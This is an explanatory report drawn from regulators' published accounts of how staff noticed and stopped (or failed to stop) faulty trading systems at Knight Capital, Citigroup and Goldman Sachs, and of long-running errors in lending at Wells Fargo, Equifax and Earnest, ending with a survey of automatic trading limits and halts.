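When regulators fine a trading firm, they often publish an account of what its staff saw and did, sometimes timed to the second. These accounts show how supervisors behaved when a live system went wrong. Two of the most detailed concern Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and Citigroup's London broker.

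### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight added code to its router so that its customers could take part. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

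The technician who installed the new code in late July 2012 missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. The flag now marked orders for the new programme on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight's first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

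The SEC calls the emails a potential opportunity to fix the fault before trading began. To recognize the danger, a recipient would have had to know that Power Peg should no longer have been on the servers, and to see that an error in a few early orders could also affect the much larger number due at 9:30. The SEC does not say how many other automatic emails the same people received on a normal morning, so it is hard to judge how much these 97 would have stood out.

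Once the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to exchanges. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. But the account collected such trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Their main risk screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so viewers had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy and then showed inaccurate figures.

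Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. Certain strategies of one trading group did have automatic shutdowns, which stopped trading when losses grew too large.

The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, an understandable guess since the code had gone into use that morning. But those servers still had Power Peg on them, so incoming orders now started it there too. The SEC does not give the time of this attempted repair, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the loss the attempt caused.

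Knight had no procedures to guide staff through an incident like this. In the SEC's view, the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million if staff had disconnected the router five minutes after the opening. This figure is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could later sell the shares, but a smaller position should also have been easier to sell.

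### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated Citigroup's mistaken sale and fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA supervises market conduct, and the PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk of a client's trade. It was a UK bank holiday, and the tool traders could use to work out the list of shares was unavailable. At 08:54, the trader therefore entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the amount of money. Since each unit was worth about $7,700, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

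The trader did check the size, using a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the basket's true value.

The box with 711 warnings appeared at 08:56. Only 65 were hard blocks, and these stopped only the orders concerned. The basket had also triggered a soft block at $100 million. This warning might have exposed the mistake if it had given the basket's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only a message that the software could not find the value. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them.

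The trader then clicked "OK" in a second and final confirmation box, which showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The number of warnings in the first box easily explains why it didn't stop the trader. But the second box showed the crucial total in one short table, so a clearer display might not have been enough.

The orders reached Citigroup's execution algorithm at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, each for an order above $25 million. The team that normally watched this screen was on leave, and an employee on another desk, which mainly looked after orders from outside clients, had started covering for them eight minutes earlier. The FCA found that the absent team was understaffed and had had a vacancy for a year.

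The covering desk did not pass on the alerts. As European share prices fell and clients asked why, its staff telephoned trading desks inside the firm and searched newswires for the cause. They could have found it from the alerts on the monitoring screen, which linked the orders to a single desk and trader. They learned of Citigroup's part in the fall from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

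At 09:07, the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system showed that Citigroup had an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. The trader went back to the order screen, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

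Like the suppliers who adjusted credit limits, the trader had information that the software lacked, in this case what the position should have been. The covering employee could see that the orders were large but did not have that figure to compare them with, and a phone call to the trader would have provided it.

A separate risk team monitored trading for signs of disorder. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

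This team received only eight of the alerts because its system had filtered out the rest. The official accounts are inconsistent about which type of alert was filtered. In one passage, both the FCA and the PRA call them information alerts, which would mean the large-order alerts from the first six seconds. Elsewhere, both call them suspension alerts, which appeared when an automatic limit halted an order. The numbers fit suspension alerts better, since the PRA counts 234 of those and says the system removed 226, leaving eight. If the system had removed the information alerts instead, the team would have lost its earliest warning, which came before most of the selling.

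### What automatic limits stopped and what people stopped

The FCA traced the basket through each stage of Citigroup's systems, which makes it possible to compare the automatic controls with the people.

| What stopped the orders | When | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | Entry | $248 billion |
| Rejections because of missing data or closed markets | Arrival at the execution system | $7 billion |
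| Automatic suspensions | During trading | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 09:10:30 | About $25 billion |
| Nothing: Citigroup sold the shares | 08:56:40 to 09:10:30 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The only person who stopped any of it was the trader who had made the mistake, not anyone on the monitoring teams.

The 94% figure overstates how well the limits worked. They let through orders worth hundreds of times the intended sale. The rejections for missing data and closed markets helped partly by luck, since they would also have stopped a sensible order. Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion after nearly 14 minutes because the execution algorithm was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day.

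The trader's cancellation mattered more than its share of the total suggests, because it ended the selling. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. Without the cancellation, it would have sold about $3.5 billion at that rate by 09:31, when the risk team sent its email, and more while that email went unanswered. This estimate is probably too high, because further automatic suspensions might have reduced the selling.

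A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order without relying on anyone to notice the error. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had only the soft block at $100 million. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup gave London the same $4 billion hard block and cut its limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million.

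Staff had also weakened one of the limits. Citigroup's internal circuit breaker originally suspended orders when a price moved 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, the same desk that covered the alerts in 2022 raised the limit to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken sale. The circuit breaker suspended only eight orders during that sale. According to the FCA, a 5% limit would have suspended more, and Citigroup would have sold less. Raising the limit may have been sensible in March 2020, since a 5% limit would have halted many sound orders that month, but leaving the change in place for two years caused the harm.

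### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

At Goldman Sachs, an automatic limit worked, but an employee switched it off. The bank traded options, contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. One of its systems kept a list of trades that Goldman was willing to make with clients under certain conditions. The system was supposed to send one of these offers to an exchange only after finding a matching client order.

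Goldman changed the system the day before the incident without telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored its options trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). A mistake in the new settings turned the conditional offers into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. A price check should have caught many of them, but Goldman allowed a much wider range of prices before the opening than during the day.

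Goldman also had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing order messages once they became too frequent. The faulty orders triggered these, but a Mission Control employee lifted the blocks. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the case, states that staff lifted them repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority to do so and that no one objected. He had not asked the options traders for permission. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the circuit breakers and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand the policy.

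Lifting the block may not have seemed reckless at the time. A rate limit stops busy programs as well as faulty ones, so an employee who has seen it stop harmless orders will expect the next stop to be harmless too. An automatic stop gives people time to think, but they still have to work out whether something is wrong, and this employee did not know the most useful fact, which was that the system had just changed.

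Others at the bank did recognise the problem. SEC Actions notes that Goldman stopped creating new orders and began cancelling the existing ones before the market opened, but it did not finish in time. About 1.5 million options contracts were traded within minutes of the opening.

Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million. The exchanges removed about 92% of the potential loss, after everyone inside the bank had failed to prevent it, by cancelling many of the trades or adjusting their prices under rules for obvious errors. Those rules suited this mistake well, because a price of $1 for every contract is plainly wrong. They are less suited to an unwanted purchase at the going price, which looks much like any other trade.

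Staff can also change a limit long before anything goes wrong. According to the PRA, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum trade size in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, and 31 of those changes raised it. None had the required approval, and the traders did not know they needed it. A risk manager who relied on that limit might not have known its current level.

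### Citigroup's earlier incidents

While investigating the 2022 sale, the PRA also found smaller incidents at the same firm that would probably not have led to a public report on their own.

In May 2018, a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup. To do this, Citigroup planned to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares in one company at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. Both orders exceeded the exchange's €20 million order limit, and the exchange rejected them.

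The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares at any price, into the closing auction. It did not see the rejected sale until after the auction. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The monitoring software did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another. Ranking would probably have put the alerts for the purchase and the matching sale near the top, since the orders were for one and a half times the normal daily trading volume. The software also did not link the two orders, and the trader had not told the desk about either.

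This case is unusual because the staff acted in time and with full authority, yet caused the loss. If they had ignored both alerts, the client's transfer would have failed that evening, but Citigroup would not have bought the 2 million shares. The staff knew that an order had been rejected and how to resend it, but they did not know what the order was for.

The second incident, in November 2020, involved the same desk as the mistaken sale of 2022. A trader was preparing to offset the risk of a $12.5 million client trade when a warning appeared about price limits on some of the orders. The trader closed the warning, and later said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. This time there was a real fault, because a software update had mistakenly applied clients' price limits to Citigroup's own trades. Nobody had told the desk about the update.

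The trader became suspicious because the orders were taking so long to complete, discussed it with a colleague and removed the limit. The firm suffered only a minor loss. Alert fatigue plausibly explains the dismissed warning, but the incident also shows that a person can catch an error by knowing how long a trade should take. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that managers in another part of its share-trading business did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks. Without monitoring, those managers could not tell which warnings traders had learned to ignore.

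In May 2021, a single client order at Citigroup set off a stream of about 600 orders a second, all for the same stock. An exchange noticed at 14:27, before Citigroup did. A Citigroup IT support team asked a trading desk for approval and then cancelled the original order by hand, which ended the stream by 14:45. By then the software had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the stream had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

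Citigroup's risk teams had received no alert. In January, the firm had asked its technology staff to switch off some duplicate checks. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on repeated orders, volume and price. The alert depended on the repeated-order check, so the risk teams could not tell the failure from a normal afternoon. The exchange could see only the orders the firm sent, but that information did not depend on the broken check.

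### Which part of the response took longest

The table divides each response into the time taken to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. It leaves out the November 2020 incident, for which the PRA gives no times.

| Incident | Until someone noticed | Diagnosis | Action | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Senior staff saw the positions at the opening; 97 emails had gone unread | Most of the 45 minutes | A failed repair during the diagnosis, then a stop | Diagnosis |
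| Goldman, 2013 | Before the opening | Before the opening | Cancellation still unfinished at the opening | Probably action |
| Citigroup, 2018 | After the auction had closed, for the rejected sale | Not timed | Too late to matter | Noticing |
| Citigroup, 2021 | About 12 minutes (estimate) | Root cause found later | Up to 18 minutes after the exchange noticed | Approval and action, not timed separately |
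| Citigroup, 2022 | About 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes, together with the action | Several attempts to cancel | Noticing |

In the 2022 case, the response-time model gives a rough estimate of the loss from each delay. Citigroup lost an average of about $3.5 million a minute while the shares were selling. The ten minutes before the trader noticed would then account for about $36 million, and finding and cancelling the order for the other $12 million. A stop button that worked at the first attempt would have saved only part of the $12 million.

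The delay came at a different stage in each incident, so the remedies would differ too. Someone watching the right screen could have shortened the 2022 incident a great deal. Better monitoring would have helped Knight little after 9:30, because senior staff were already watching the position grow. They needed permission to disconnect the router without first knowing what was wrong with it. Someone who understood the 97 emails could have prevented the loss without having to hurry.

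A firm can stop harmful trading before it knows the cause. In 2021, Citigroup's IT staff cancelled the original order, and an investigation then found the cause within two days. The firm could do this because a single client order had generated all the others. At Knight, 212 customer orders had triggered the fault, and the firm's router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted sound orders too, which may help explain why staff tried to repair it first.

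The incidents also suggest that firms should make it easier to stop a system than to restart one. Citigroup's IT staff asked for approval before cancelling an order that was flooding an exchange, while Goldman's employee lifted a series of automatic blocks without asking anyone. If Citigroup's staff could have cancelled the order without approval, and Goldman's employee had needed approval to lift the blocks, the flood would probably have ended sooner and fewer of Goldman's faulty orders would have reached the market. Such a policy would also lead to some unnecessary stops.

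The delays in these incidents lasted minutes, and most came from missing information, unclear authority or people looking in the wrong place. Firms can change all of these things, which makes the delays more encouraging than the timing of high-frequency races. But Knight and Citigroup were lucky that their losses built up over 45 and 14 minutes, respectively. If the same positions had built up in ten seconds, supervisors could not have stopped them in time, even with better information and clearer authority.

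### The failures that never become public

Official reports are a poor guide to how often supervisors succeed, because a failure that someone stops early seldom leads to a published order. Suppose a firm has 200 faults in ten years, and its staff stop 190 of them within a minute at little cost. Two of the other ten become so expensive that a regulator publishes a report. Anyone who reads only the reports will see two failures, although staff quickly stopped 95% of the faults.

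The same problem affects automatic limits, because regulators do not publish reports about bad orders that a hard block rejected in full. Comparing limits and people within a single incident avoids some of this bias, but only for incidents in which both let some bad orders through.

Regulators also write these reports to explain why a firm broke the rules, so they focus on missing controls more than on what staff were thinking. Goldman and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's. None of the reports includes the trader's own explanation for clicking "OK" on $196 billion, or the covering employee's for not acting on 284 alerts.

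Trading firms' internal incident reports are less selective. In *Human factors in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2016) analysed 750 incidents from such reports, about 1% of trades. Experts sorted the incidents with FINANS, a system Leaver and Reader developed to collect trading incidents and classify them by the human errors behind them. An incident could have more than one cause.

Slips and lapses, such as typing a number in the wrong field, contributed to 61% of the incidents. Poor situation awareness, meaning people did not understand what was happening around them, contributed to 51%, and poor teamwork to 40%. Poor situation awareness and poor teamwork were the most common problems in the most serious incidents.

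This fits the 2022 sale at Citigroup. It began with a slip, but it became expensive because the covering desk did not connect the alerts with the falling market and the two monitoring teams barely communicated. Training traders to type more carefully would reduce the number of incidents, but it might do little about the worst ones. However, the percentages show which problems experts identified, not how much fixing each one would have helped. A lapse in awareness is easy to find after a loss, since someone who had fully understood the situation would usually have prevented the loss.

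If 1% of trades are faulty, about two-thirds of the alerts from the detector in the earlier example will be true, compared with 1.9% if one trade in 10,000 is faulty. But many of these incidents may have been too small to justify stopping anything. If only one incident in 100 is serious, serious incidents affect one trade in 10,000, and few alerts will be for serious incidents unless the detector can distinguish them from minor ones.

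Near misses, errors that someone catches before they do harm, provide some of the missing evidence on success. Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018), in *Near misses in financial trading*, examined near-miss reports to find out which skills and systems had prevented a loss. They concluded that situation awareness and teamwork appeared to matter everywhere as a "last line" of defence. People do intercept trading errors, apparently through the same abilities that were lacking in the worst incidents. Near-miss reports alone cannot give a success rate, because they leave out the errors that nobody caught. They may also leave out the quickest corrections, since a trader who fixes a typing mistake within two seconds may not report it.

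The public cases described here date from 2012 to 2022 and involved conventional software. They are weaker evidence about trading by AI agents, which may fail in less familiar ways. Supervisors would still find it difficult to work out what a system is doing while it continues to trade.

Firms can learn from smaller failures only if they look beyond the immediate cause. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight tested its backup systems over a weekend. One desk was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system involved and added the test data to a list of things to check. The SEC criticised it for not asking more broadly whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from any of its systems, including the router.

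## Lending errors that went unnoticed for weeks or years

Supervisors at Knight and Citigroup had minutes to stop a loss. Lenders often have days for each decision, yet a faulty lending system can still run for years. Three well-documented US cases involve a mortgage calculation at Wells Fargo, wrong credit scores from Equifax, and loan underwriting at the student lender Earnest. In principle, such errors can show up in a single file, in a pattern across many files, or in a customer's complaint.

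### Wells Fargo's mortgage modifications, 2010 to 2018

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury set up the Home Affordable Modification Program to help struggling borrowers keep their homes. It paid mortgage companies $1,000 for each loan they permanently modified and set rules on which borrowers qualified. Wells Fargo used a software tool to apply those rules.

The tool overstated attorneys' fees, so some borrowers who qualified never received an offer. Borrowers who sued the bank alleged that the tool should have capped the fees at the program's maximum but instead added the maximum to the actual fees, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022). If a borrower's actual fees were $1,800 and the maximum was $2,500, the tool should have used $1,800 but, by this account,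 would have used $4,300.

An employee reading that file would have seen $4,300 in legal costs, which might not have looked odd for a borrower facing foreclosure. To find the mistake, she would have had to compare the figure with the lawyer's bill or recalculate it from the program's rules. A whole day with the file would not have given her a reason to do either.

The error ran from at least 2011 to April 2018, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement in which Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings. The bank itself traced affected accounts back to 2010. Its staff became aware of the problem in late 2013, but concluded that it had not prevented anyone from getting a modification. They tried to correct the calculation, but in March 2018 the bank found that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. The error therefore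 continued for more than four years after the first warning. The bank had the authority and time to fix it, but its staff misjudged how it affected borrowers.

Alicia Hernandez, who brought the lawsuit, lost her New Jersey condominium to foreclosure in 2015, when the bank had noticed the problem but did not yet understand it. In 2018, she received a letter explaining the miscalculation and a check for about $15,000. Wells Fargo could have limited the harm in 2013 by pausing foreclosures on borrowers the tool had rejected while someone recalculated their applications. This would have been like stopping a suspect trading program before diagnosing the fault, though the bank would have carried more unpaid loans in the meantime.

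The bank also took years to work out whom it had harmed. In August 2018, it reported that it had wrongly denied help to about 625 customers and foreclosed on 400 of them, and it set aside $8 million (Fortune, 2018). By November, an expanded internal review had raised the counts to 870 customers denied help and 545 foreclosures (WFAE, 2018). A class action then settled the claims of 505 borrowers who had lost their homes, and the bank later identified another 741. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ultimately counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts with various wrong outcomes, for which the bank was paying $77.2 million.

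Wells Fargo said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the denials and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). This is partly fair, because these borrowers were already behind on their payments and some would probably have lost their homes even with a modification. The number of foreclosures that followed a wrong decision is therefore probably higher than the number a correct calculation would have prevented.

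Wells Fargo also made a smaller error that would have been easier to spot in a single file. From July 2013 to September 2018, it wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as dead and so did not consider them for a type of loan modification that required no application. Anyone who saw a recent letter from the borrower in the file could have caught the mistake, but staff had little reason to open these files because the bank had not assessed the borrowers.

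### Equifax's wrong credit scores, 2022

From March 17 to April 6, 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders some miscalculated credit scores. It blamed a coding issue that arose during a change to one of its servers, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. The mortgage company Freddie Mac told its clients that about 12% of the scores released in those three weeks might have been wrong. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had moved by 25 points or more.

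Suppose an applicant's correct credit score is 705, the lender's cut-off is 680, and Equifax sends 678. The score would not look unusual to the underwriter, because many people really do have a score of 678. She might check it against the applicant's credit report, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What Equifax’s credit score errors mean for consumers* (2022) says the errors did not show up on credit reports. She would probably find a good report with a slightly low score, which she sees often.

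A second score from another bureau might have made her suspicious, but scores from different bureaus often disagree, so a 27-point gap would have been weak evidence of a fault.

The lender might not have noticed the errors in its usual reports on applicants either. Some scores were more than 20 points too high and others more than 20 points too low, according to Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, so the errors would have partly cancelled out in an average. Even if 12% of all scores had been 20 points too low and none too high, the average would have fallen by only 2.4 points.

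Equifax was in a much better position to find the fault because it could score the same people before and after the server change. If 12% of scores were wrong, a random sample of 50 people would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one person with a wrong score.

According to Newser's *Credit Scores for Millions Were Wrong* (2022), Equifax fixed the error on April 6 but didn't begin telling lenders until May, and it made a public statement in August. A lender that relied on the May notice could not have started correcting its decisions until at least six weeks after the first wrong scores arrived. By then, an applicant might have accepted a more expensive loan elsewhere.

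Once Equifax supplied corrected scores, lenders could find many of the affected decisions by listing everyone whose old and new scores fell on opposite sides of a cut-off. Equifax said that only a small number of people might have received a different decision. That is plausible, since a shift from 780 to 755 often doesn't affect the decision, but the estimate came from the company's own initial analysis, and Equifax was still working with lenders to determine the actual effect.

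### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about both its underwriting models and its underwriters, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the allegations in detail.

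Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The office alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be rejected or to get worse loan terms. The document does not give the size of the difference.

An underwriter could have seen this effect on different racial groups only by comparing many applicants. In a single file, a lower score for an applicant whose college had a high default rate might have seemed reasonable, since the rate could help predict her risk. The office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for the effect. Earnest also required written certification to its compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met its fair-lending policy, but according to the office, the compliance officer never received any.

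Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But the office alleges that, in practice, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a lower rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

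Earnest did not routinely record how underwriters made these exceptions, so it could not reliably tell whether they corrected the model's mistakes or added new ones. In the field studies, discretion helped most when reviewers had information that the model lacked. A model could also use the fact that an applicant works at a law firm, and a lender could check whether that fact predicts repayment.

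The office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model that learns an underwriter's unexplained preference for certain careers applies it to every applicant, not just those whose files she handles, and later reviewers see the result as the model's recommendation.

### Which signals could have revealed the errors

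The table gives a rough judgement of what each signal could have revealed. Wells Fargo's internal reviews and the Massachusetts investigation both examined more than individual decisions.

| Error | Single file | Pattern across files | Customer complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo: attorneys' fees | Only if someone recalculated the fees | Yes, by comparing the fees used with the fees billed | Weak: borrowers had little way to know |
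| Wells Fargo: borrowers marked as dead | Yes, if the file showed recent contact | Yes, by checking against death records | Weak: borrowers had not applied |
| Equifax: wrong scores | No | Yes, by scoring the same people before and after the change | Weak: credit reports looked normal |
| Earnest: college default rates | No | Yes, by comparing results by race | Weak: applicants saw only their own result |
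| Earnest: unrecorded overrides | Rarely | Only with better records | Weak, for the same reason |

When the same error affects thousands of files, the wrong figure starts to look normal. An experienced reviewer may be less suspicious of it than a new reviewer because she has seen it so often.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve this. If two underwriters each miss 20% of forged payslips and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if both rely on the same wrong credit score, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

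### What sampling can add

A lender can find many systematic errors by recalculating a small sample of decisions from the original documents and the written rules. The checker needs to do this without the lender's own tool, which would produce the same wrong answer.

A checker should review the calculation as well as the final decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited another error in a Wells Fargo tool, which miscalculated escrow (the money a lender collects for costs such as property tax) on 76,720 accounts between March 2013 and October 2014. The error led to about 184 wrong denials, or one for every 417 accounts. A checker who sampled 100 of those accounts and looked only for wrong denials would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding any. Recalculating the escrow would have revealed an error in all 100.

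Sampling can also show whether a repair has worked. Wells Fargo corrected one error in its fee calculation in October 2015, but a related error continued until 2018. Rerunning a few hundred rejected applications through the repaired tool, and recalculating them by hand, might have exposed the second error within weeks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later required Wells Fargo to test these tools after changing them, and required independent testing of whether modification decisions were accurate (*Consent Order*, 2021). The OCC ended the order in March 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025).

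Recalculation can show only that a tool has departed from its rules, not that the rules are bad. If Earnest's model had applied its college default rates exactly as designed, a checker recalculating scores by hand would have found no errors.

### What outcome monitoring can add

Monitoring overall results can catch bad rules as well as broken software, if the lender compares the right groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants. It reruns all the applications without the college default rate, and the figures become 59% and 54%. The gap falls from 12 percentage points to 5, so the college variable accounts for more than half of it. The lender can then check how much worse the model predicts defaults without that variable. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' race has to estimate it, which makes the comparison less precise.

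Monitoring works best when an error begins suddenly. In the earlier example of a broken data feed, the approval rate jumped from 60 to 68 percent within days. But the Treasury launched its modification program in 2009, and Wells Fargo's affected accounts date back to 2010, so the bank had little error-free history for comparison. A chart of its approval rate could have looked steady for eight years because the tool was wrong for almost the whole period.

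Wrong decisions can also be too few to noticeably change the total. The escrow error caused about nine wrong denials a month, which a large bank would struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation. Repayment figures would not have helped either, because a lender cannot observe how a borrower would have done with help it refused (the selective-labels problem). The OCC therefore told Wells Fargo to report how well its tools produced correct decisions, which requires someone to first determine what the correct decisions were.

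### What appeals and complaints can add

A borrower's complaint can bring in facts that neither the file nor the totals contain, for example that she is alive or that she paid last month. But she can challenge a decision effectively only if the lender tells her the real reason for it.

At Earnest, employees who declined an application by hand had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out some or all of the educational factors that the models used, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and employees picked another reason when the true one was missing. An applicant whose college had lowered her score might then have read that her income was too low. If she appealed with proof of a higher income, neither she nor the person handling the appeal would have examined the effect of her college. In other cases, the system could not produce a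 specific reason, so an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application without seeing how it had reached that result.

Even an error that customers can see may last for years. Wells Fargo sometimes let car-loan borrowers postpone a payment, then recorded the wrong date or none at all and charged them late fees. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, this went on from at least 2011 to at least March 2019 and affected more than 688,000 accounts. The wrongful fees came to $26.5 million, or about $39 per account, an amount many borrowers may not have thought worth disputing.

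A lender can also resolve each complaint correctly and still miss the cause. If 40 borrowers dispute a late fee and 40 different employees refund it, each employee sees only one small mistake. Someone who reads all 40 complaints together can see that every borrower had recently postponed a payment. The OCC required Wells Fargo to combine its complaints about mortgage help in this way and to have its internal auditors review how the bank looked for root causes.

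Appeals need an independent calculation too. Even if a borrower has a legal right to human review, an employee who reruns the same tool will confirm the original mistake. If the employee instead recalculates the fees from the lawyer's bill and finds an error, the lender can search for every other borrower whose fees the tool calculated the same way, including those who never appealed.

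## Automatic limits, kill switches and trading halts

Appeals, samples and monitoring reports depend on a person to find an error and act on it. An automatic control acts by itself when a number crosses a limit, so it can respond within seconds, when a trading supervisor often cannot. People still choose the limit, decide when to change it, and restart the system after a stop.

### What each control measures

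A price limit compares an order's price with a reference, such as the last trade. If the last trade was at $50 and the limit is 5%, the software rejects an offer to sell at $40. But it accepts an order to sell 20 million shares at $49.90, which only a size limit would catch. A message-rate limit caps the number of orders sent over a short period. A limit of 100 orders a second would stop a program stuck in a fast loop, but not one that sends a single wrong order every minute.

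A firm-wide exposure limit caps the total of the firm's positions, and its usefulness depends on what the firm counts toward that total. Suppose the limit is $50 million, and the firm holds $30 million of shares and has unfilled orders to buy another $15 million. A new $10 million buy order would pass a check that counts only completed trades but fail one that also counts unfilled orders, because the total could reach $55 million.

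Whether a firm subtracts sales from purchases when it measures exposure matters even more. Knight's faulty router bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If the firm subtracts, the exposure is only $350 million, and a $1 billion limit would never have triggered. If it adds the two, the exposure is $6.65 billion, and at Knight's average rate the same limit would have triggered after about seven minutes.

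| Control | Trigger | Automatic action | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or size limit | One order falls outside a set range | Rejects the order or shows a warning | The range, and how to correct the order |
| Message-rate limit | Too many messages in a short period | Blocks further messages | Whether the program is faulty or just busy |
| Firm-wide exposure limit | Positions and open orders exceed a total | Blocks orders that would add to the total | Which positions to reduce |
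| Kill switch | A person's command, or a preset loss | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Whether to press it, and what to do with the remaining positions |
| Single-stock price band | A share's price reaches the edge of a permitted range | Prevents trades outside the range, then pauses trading if the price stays there | What price to offer when trading resumes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Pauses US share trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Whether to buy, sell or wait |

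The first four controls protect against one firm's mistakes, while the last two apply to everyone trading the share or the market, whatever caused the fall.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

One of the best-known automatic halts stopped trading for five seconds during the flash crash of 2010. It was in the E-mini, a futures contract used to bet on the S&P 500 or protect against a fall in it. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), responded with its own account the next day.

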